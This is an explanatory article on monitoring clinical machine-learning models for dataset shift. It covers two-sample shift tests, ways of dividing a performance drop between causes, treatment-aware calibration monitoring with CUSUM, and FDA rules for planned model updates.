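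In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) report that one hospital paused its sepsis model's alerts because of complaints from nurses, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. They counted the same model's alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems. Between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the number of patients a day fell from 10,159 to 6,634, while alerts a day rose from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

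Some of that rise could have happened without any fault in the model. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If none of the patients who stayed away would have had an alert, the original 953 alerts would have covered 14% of the smaller total. The rest of the rise came from additional alerts. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their figures describe the extra work for staff but not how many alerts were wrong.

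A hospital that monitors a model can work in this order:

1. Check that the model still receives the data it was built for.
2. Test whether its inputs have changed.
3. Measure its performance when outcomes arrive.
4. Work out how much each change contributed to any drop.
5. Recalibrate the model, retrain it, restrict its use or withdraw it.

If the danger is immediate, the hospital should pause the model first and look for the cause afterwards, as Michigan did.

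### Data feeds

A sudden drop may come from software rather than patients. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. Its performance dropped suddenly when the hospital replaced the data system CareVue with MetaVision, which recorded the same measurements slightly differently. After the researchers changed the model's inputs, it worked with both systems.

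Diagnosis codes can change in the same way. When American insurers moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the recorded frequency of one in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell by more than 20%, according to claims from over 18 million adults. Separately, new codes and payment categories for sepsis led almost immediately to a 2.8-fold increase in recorded severe sepsis, while the reported death rate among these patients fell. A model that predicts a coded diagnosis can therefore lose accuracy because the definition of its target has changed.

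When staff already know about such a change, they can report it sooner than statistical monitoring would detect it. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that a hospital's IT staff flag every institution-wide change that affects a model's inputs, and that clinicians report changes in their own practice, such as new documentation templates. When a model moves to a new setting, they suggest running it at first with its output hidden from clinicians.

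### Tests for a change in the inputs

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of records could have come from the same distribution. It needs no outcomes, so a hospital can run it the day the data arrive. Records with many variables are hard to compare directly, so *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) first reduced each record to a few numbers, then tested whether the distribution of those numbers had changed.

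The best method overall used the deployed model's own predictions. A classifier that sorts images into ten classes gives each image ten probabilities. For each class, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of that class's probability in the old and new data. Each of the ten tests could raise a false alarm, so each uses a significance level of 0.05/10 = 0.005 to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or below.

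Another method trains a domain classifier on half of the data to tell old records from new ones. If the classifier does significantly better than guessing on the other half, the distributions differ.

Rabanser and colleagues tried these methods on two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects). They added noise, rotated or shifted the images, removed examples of one class, or combined such changes. The table gives the share of simulated shifts that each method detected.

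| Method | 20 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on the model's predicted probabilities | 28% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Tests on every pixel | 15% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Domain classifier | 3% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The size of the shift mattered as much as the method. Tests on the model's predictions detected 82% of the large shifts with 100 images, but only 54% of the small ones with 10,000. When the researchers altered only a tenth of the images, the detection rate was 25% with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. A hospital could therefore admit many patients before such a test detected a new disease that affected only a few of them.

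No single test suits every type of shift. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) notes that tests on the inputs are more sensitive to changes in the input distribution, while tests on predictions were designed to detect changes in how common each class is. It recommends combining several detectors and adapting their significance levels, because a hospital rarely knows in advance which type of shift to expect.

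### Harmless and harmful shifts

With enough data, a two-sample test will detect differences that do not matter. Suppose patients' ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, and the average age rises by 0.2 years. With 100,000 patients in each period, the difference is three times its standard error, so the test raises an alarm, though the change would affect hardly any model.

Rabanser and colleagues found similar cases in real datasets. In one, the old data showed 100 objects from one side and the new data showed them from the other. The tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They also detected a harmless shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers had assumed to be a random split. The digit 6 leaned slightly to the right in the training set (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰).

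To find out whether a shift does harm, they suggest labelling the new cases that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, and checking the model on those. In their experiments, this approximated accuracy on the new data well, with 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than the full sample needed. Because the selected cases are the most unusual, the check may make the model look worse than it is overall if only some patients have changed. That is acceptable for an early warning, but a hospital should not publish the result as the model's accuracy.

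Tests for adverse shift are designed to detect only harmful changes in the data. One of them, D-SOS, gives every case an outlier score, which can be a measure of the model's uncertainty. It raises an alarm only if high scores are disproportionately common in the new data. If a ward fills up with patients whose outcomes are unusually easy to predict, a two-sample test will detect the change, but D-SOS will not raise an alarm. D-SOS depends on the score being higher where the model makes mistakes, so it can miss errors that the model makes with high confidence.

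The opposite error, missing a harmful shift, is more dangerous. No test on the inputs can detect a change in P(Y|X) alone, such as the one a new admission policy would cause in the asthma case. The hospital has to wait for outcomes to discover this kind of shift. If the model predicts readmission within 30 days, the wait is at least a month after each patient goes home.

### How to divide a drop between two causes

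Once outcomes show that performance has fallen, the hospital needs to know why, because different causes call for different repairs. The difficulty is that simultaneous changes can magnify each other. In an invented example, 80% of a hospital's patients used to be easy cases and 20% hard ones. Now half are easy and half are hard. The model's error on easy cases is still 5%, but its error on hard cases has risen from 20% to 30%. The total error was

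0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%

and is now

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%.

Performance drops by 9.5 percentage points. To measure the effect of the new case mix, an analyst can change the mix and keep the old error rates, which gives an overall error of 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%. The mix then accounts for 4.5 points of the drop, and the higher error on hard cases accounts for the other 5. If the analyst changes the error rates first instead, the overall error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, so the higher error accounts for only 2 points and the mix accounts for 7.5.

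| Order of replacement | Due to case mix | Due to changed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix first | 4.5 points | 5 points |
| Relation first | 7.5 points | 2 points |
| Shapley value (average) | 6 points | 3.5 points |

The two orders differ by 3 points because hard cases became 30 percentage points more common and the error on them rose by 10 points (0.3 × 10 = 3). Neither change alone would have caused this part of the drop. The Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint gain among players, averages over all possible orders, so it splits the 3 points equally between the two changes. This equal split is a convention, and the data don't determine a more correct one.

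### Comparing only the patients both settings have

The calculation assumed that easy and hard cases both occurred before and after the change. If a hospital starts to treat children and had none before, there is no old error rate for children to compare with the new one. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, handle this with a shared distribution S, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both settings:

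s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p is the density of the inputs in the old setting and q the density in the new one. Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average loss on inputs x in the old and new settings. The change in loss is then the sum of three terms:

- E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], the effect of moving from the old inputs to the shared ones. It is large if difficult but familiar cases have become more common.
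- E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P], the effect of the changed relation between inputs and outcome, measured on the shared inputs.
- E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], the effect of moving from the shared inputs to the new ones. It is large if the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in the old data.

In the invented hospital, the shared distribution contains about 68% easy cases and 32% hard ones. The three terms are 1.8, 3.2 and 4.6 points. The first and third are both attributed to the case mix and together come to 6.3 points, close to the Shapley value of 6. Cai and colleagues warn against giving much weight to the split between those two terms, because it can be somewhat arbitrary.

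An analyst can train a classifier to tell old records from new ones, as in shift detection, instead of estimating p and q separately. With equal numbers of each, an old record's weight is proportional to the classifier's estimated probability that it is new, and a new record's weight is proportional to the estimated probability that it is old. The weights never become extreme, because they are probabilities. The method needs outcomes from the new setting, but fewer than it would take to train a new model there.

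Cai and colleagues tested this on models that predict from census data whether a person has a job. They created each problem deliberately, so they knew the right diagnosis.

| Problem in the training data | Main cause found | Repair | Accuracy in the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia records without education, used in Maryland | Changed relation | Add education | 61% → 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under | Cases rare or absent in training | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
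| Too many people aged 25 or under | Difficult but familiar cases | Reweight the existing data | 69% → 80% |

In the first case, people in Maryland had more education on average, and education affects employment. In a model without education, the relation between the remaining inputs and employment therefore changed. The method could only show that this relation had changed. Someone who knew the subject had to think of education as the cause, just as Liu and colleagues had to think of English ability in Puerto Rico.

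The same decomposition can explain why a remedy failed. Cai and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier of satellite images with one trained to learn features that look alike in old and new images. This training reduced the loss due to changes in the features' distribution but increased the loss due to a changed relation between features and labels. Accuracy on the new images was no better, though a developer who checked only whether the features matched would have thought the training had worked.

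### Attribution to causal mechanisms

A division into "inputs" and "relation" is often too coarse to act on. In *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022), Zhang, Singh and colleagues use a causal graph to divide a drop among the individual mechanisms P(V | parents of V). Each mechanism is a player in the Shapley calculation. For any set of mechanisms, the method builds a mixed distribution in which those mechanisms come from the new setting and all the others from the old one:

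P_mixed(V) = Π_(changed) P_new(V_i | parents) × Π_(unchanged) P_old(V_i | parents)

It estimates the model's loss under this distribution by reweighting the old data, with weights that again come from classifiers. A mechanism's contribution is the loss added when it joins the set of changed mechanisms, averaged over all the orders in which the mechanisms can join. The contributions add up to the total drop. A mechanism that did not change has a contribution of zero, and one whose change helped the model has a negative contribution.

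Which mechanism is responsible for a drop in performance depends on the direction of the arrows in the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts Y as φX. Suppose φ = 0.5 and the average of both variables rises from 0 to 2. The squared error increases by 1 whether Y causes X and the distribution of Y has changed, or X causes Y and the distribution of X has changed. The whole increase is due to Y's mechanism in the first case and X's in the second, but someone who sees only the performance figures cannot tell which case it is.

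Their medical test used eICU, a database of intensive-care records from across the United States. They trained a model to predict deaths at four hospitals in the Midwest and moved it to four in the South, where they limited themselves to 250 patients. To create a known problem, they removed some older patients from the Midwestern data. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age.

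The researchers then simulated a hospital acting on this finding by adding older Midwestern patients to the training data and refitting the model. Performance in the South improved by 10.8%, and the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the 250 Southern patients or on both datasets combined. The result is encouraging because the repair was specific and easy to make, but the researchers had planted the age shift themselves. The true cause of the rest of the drop is unknown, including a larger part that the method attributed to vital signs given age and demographics.

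The method assumes that the graph is correct, that the data include every variable in the graph, and that the old data contain every combination of values that occurs in the new setting. Medical data often lack some of these variables. In the aspirin example, an analyst whose graph wrongly omitted smoking and showed aspirin as a cause of cancer would see P(cancer | aspirin) differ between the hospitals and conclude that the disease had changed, even though only prescribing had changed.

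Zhang and colleagues also studied tumour detection in microscope images from five hospitals, and attributed most of the accuracy loss to P(X), the distribution of the images. They assumed that the image causes the label, because pathologists label what they see. An analyst who assumed that the tumour causes the image would divide the mechanisms differently. Under either assumption, the practical advice might be to train on more varied images.

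### Outcomes that treatment has changed

All of this assumes that the recorded outcomes are the ones the model predicts. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of sepsis without treatment. Because of the predictions, doctors treat all 100, which halves the risk. Only 20 patients develop sepsis, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital adjusts the model to predict 20%, doctors may stop treating such patients, and 40 of the next 100 would develop sepsis.

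Monitoring only the untreated patients does not solve the problem by itself. In the earlier hospital with mild and severe cases, 25% of all patients would have died without treatment, but only 16% of the patients who actually went untreated died. If doctors there had started treating patients only after the model arrived, the recorded death rate among untreated patients would have fallen by nine points, even though neither the disease nor the model's accuracy had changed. AUC and the overall error rate have the same weakness, because they depend on which patients remain untreated.

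In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) recommend monitoring untreated patients separately at each level of predicted risk. In that hospital, the death rates among untreated patients are still 10% for mild cases and 40% for severe ones, so this method raises no false alarm. They prove that the method works under either of two assumptions.

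The first assumption, a version of no unmeasured confounding, is that among patients with the same predicted risk, treatment does not depend on what would happen to them without treatment. If doctors also consider other recorded factors, the hospital can compare patients who match on those too.

The second assumption, time-constant selection bias, allows doctors to have unrecorded reasons for treating a patient, as long as the effect of those reasons stays the same. Let f be the predicted risk, A = 0 no treatment and Y(0) the untreated outcome. For every predicted risk q, the difference

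E[Y(0) | f = q] − E[Y(0) | f = q, A = 0]

must not change over time. For example, patients with a predicted risk of 40% may really have that risk on average, while those whom doctors leave untreated have a risk of only 30%. If the untreated rate later rises to 38%, the true average must have risen to 48%. The hospital cannot learn the true level this way, but it can detect the change. If doctors instead become better at spotting the sickest patients, the untreated rate will fall and the monitor may raise a false alarm or hide a real deterioration.

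That is a concern because doctors' behaviour changes as they get used to a model. Feng and colleagues cite TREWS, a sepsis warning system whose users responded to alerts based partly on their earlier experience with it. For the same reason, Feng and colleagues avoid inverse probability weighting, which would require a correct and constantly updated estimate of each patient's chance of treatment.

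### Deciding when to raise an alarm

Feng and colleagues track calibration with a cumulative sum (CUSUM), a tool from industrial quality control. In its simplest form, each untreated patient adds the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the expected risk. The monitor checks every possible starting point s and takes the largest total up to the current patient t:

C(t) = max over s of |Σ_(i=s to t) (Y_i − p_i)|

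If 30 of 50 patients with an expected risk of 40% have the event, the sum reaches 30 − 20 = 10, while chance alone would typically move it by about 3.5. Because the monitor checks the sum after each patient, it needs a higher limit than a single test would. Feng and colleagues set the limit by simulating many sequences of outcomes in which nothing has changed, to keep the false alarm rate over the whole monitoring period at a chosen level, 10% in their experiments. The actual rate was higher when few reliable records were available from before monitoring began.

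They also simulated models that developers retrain continually. The patients' outcomes followed the same pattern throughout, so a perfectly calibrated model would have set off an alarm in 10% of runs. Logistic regression came close to that rate when the monitor tested for changes in risk. Boosted decision trees set off alarms in 19% of runs, even though each update included a recalibration step. Retraining can therefore introduce errors even when there is no shift. The hospital also needs separate patients for retraining and monitoring, because otherwise the same outcomes shape both the model and its test.

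When the simulated patients did change, retraining delayed the alarm. After a large shift, the typical delay was 80 patients. After a smaller shift, the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs, often because the model had recovered before enough evidence accumulated.

Doctors' trust in the model can also delay an alarm. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the shift mainly affected high-risk patients, the monitor took much longer to detect it because almost none of those patients remained untreated. Feng and colleagues mention that a hospital could withhold the model's recommendations for randomly chosen patients where this is ethical. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) treats the choice between observational and experimental data as part of designing the monitor. A hospital first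 has to decide which causal quantity to monitor, and that determines which data and assumptions it needs.

Feng and colleagues used real data to monitor a calculator that estimates the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery. The fixed version set off an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. This is better evidence than a simulation would give that such a monitor can catch a natural shift, though nausea and vomiting are much less serious than sepsis.

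### Choosing a response

The diagnosis narrows down the repair. The table combines the recommendations of Finlayson and colleagues with those of Cai and colleagues.

| What the hospital finds | First response |
|---|---|
| A data system records the same facts differently | Correct the inputs, and retrain if the old format cannot be recovered |
| The disease has become more or less common | Recalibrate |
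| Difficult but familiar cases are more common | Reweight the old data and retrain |
| Many patients are of a kind that was rare in training | Collect data on them, and restrict use in the meantime |
| The relation between inputs and outcome has changed | Look for a missing variable, or retrain on new data |
| The cause is unknown and errors are dangerous | Withdraw the model, at least temporarily |

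Recalibration changes the predicted risks but not the ranking of patients. If the share of patients with sepsis rises from 2% to 4% and its symptoms stay the same, each patient's odds of sepsis rise by a factor of (0.04/0.96) / (0.02/0.98) ≈ 2.04. A patient whose predicted risk was 10% now has a risk of about 18%. Recalibration would not have been enough to fix the Michigan alert if fever had become a poor sign of bacterial sepsis, because the model would still have ranked feverish COVID-19 patients too high.

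Retraining requires enough new outcomes, and the situation may change again before they are available. As in the previous example, the new model may also learn low risks for patients whom treatment saved. If a prescribing or testing policy keeps changing, a predictor that is stable under such changes may be a better choice than repeated retraining. Finlayson and colleagues suggest this for several kinds of site-specific practice.

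### Rules for planned updates

In the United States, the FDA must authorise significant changes to a model sold as a medical device. The FDA's final guidance of December 2024 describes how a manufacturer can get permission in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

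Such a plan suits routine retraining on new data if it includes a test that can reject a bad update. It is less useful for an event like the pandemic because it covers only changes the manufacturer described beforehand.

Expectations for monitoring are less specific. Feng and colleagues, several of whom work at the FDA, cite principles that the FDA and Health Canada published in 2021, which include monitoring models in use. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how developers and hospitals measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in practice, and how they detect and respond to a decline. The request set no new requirements, so a hospital still has to decide who monitors a model, which outcomes they collect and who may switch it off.
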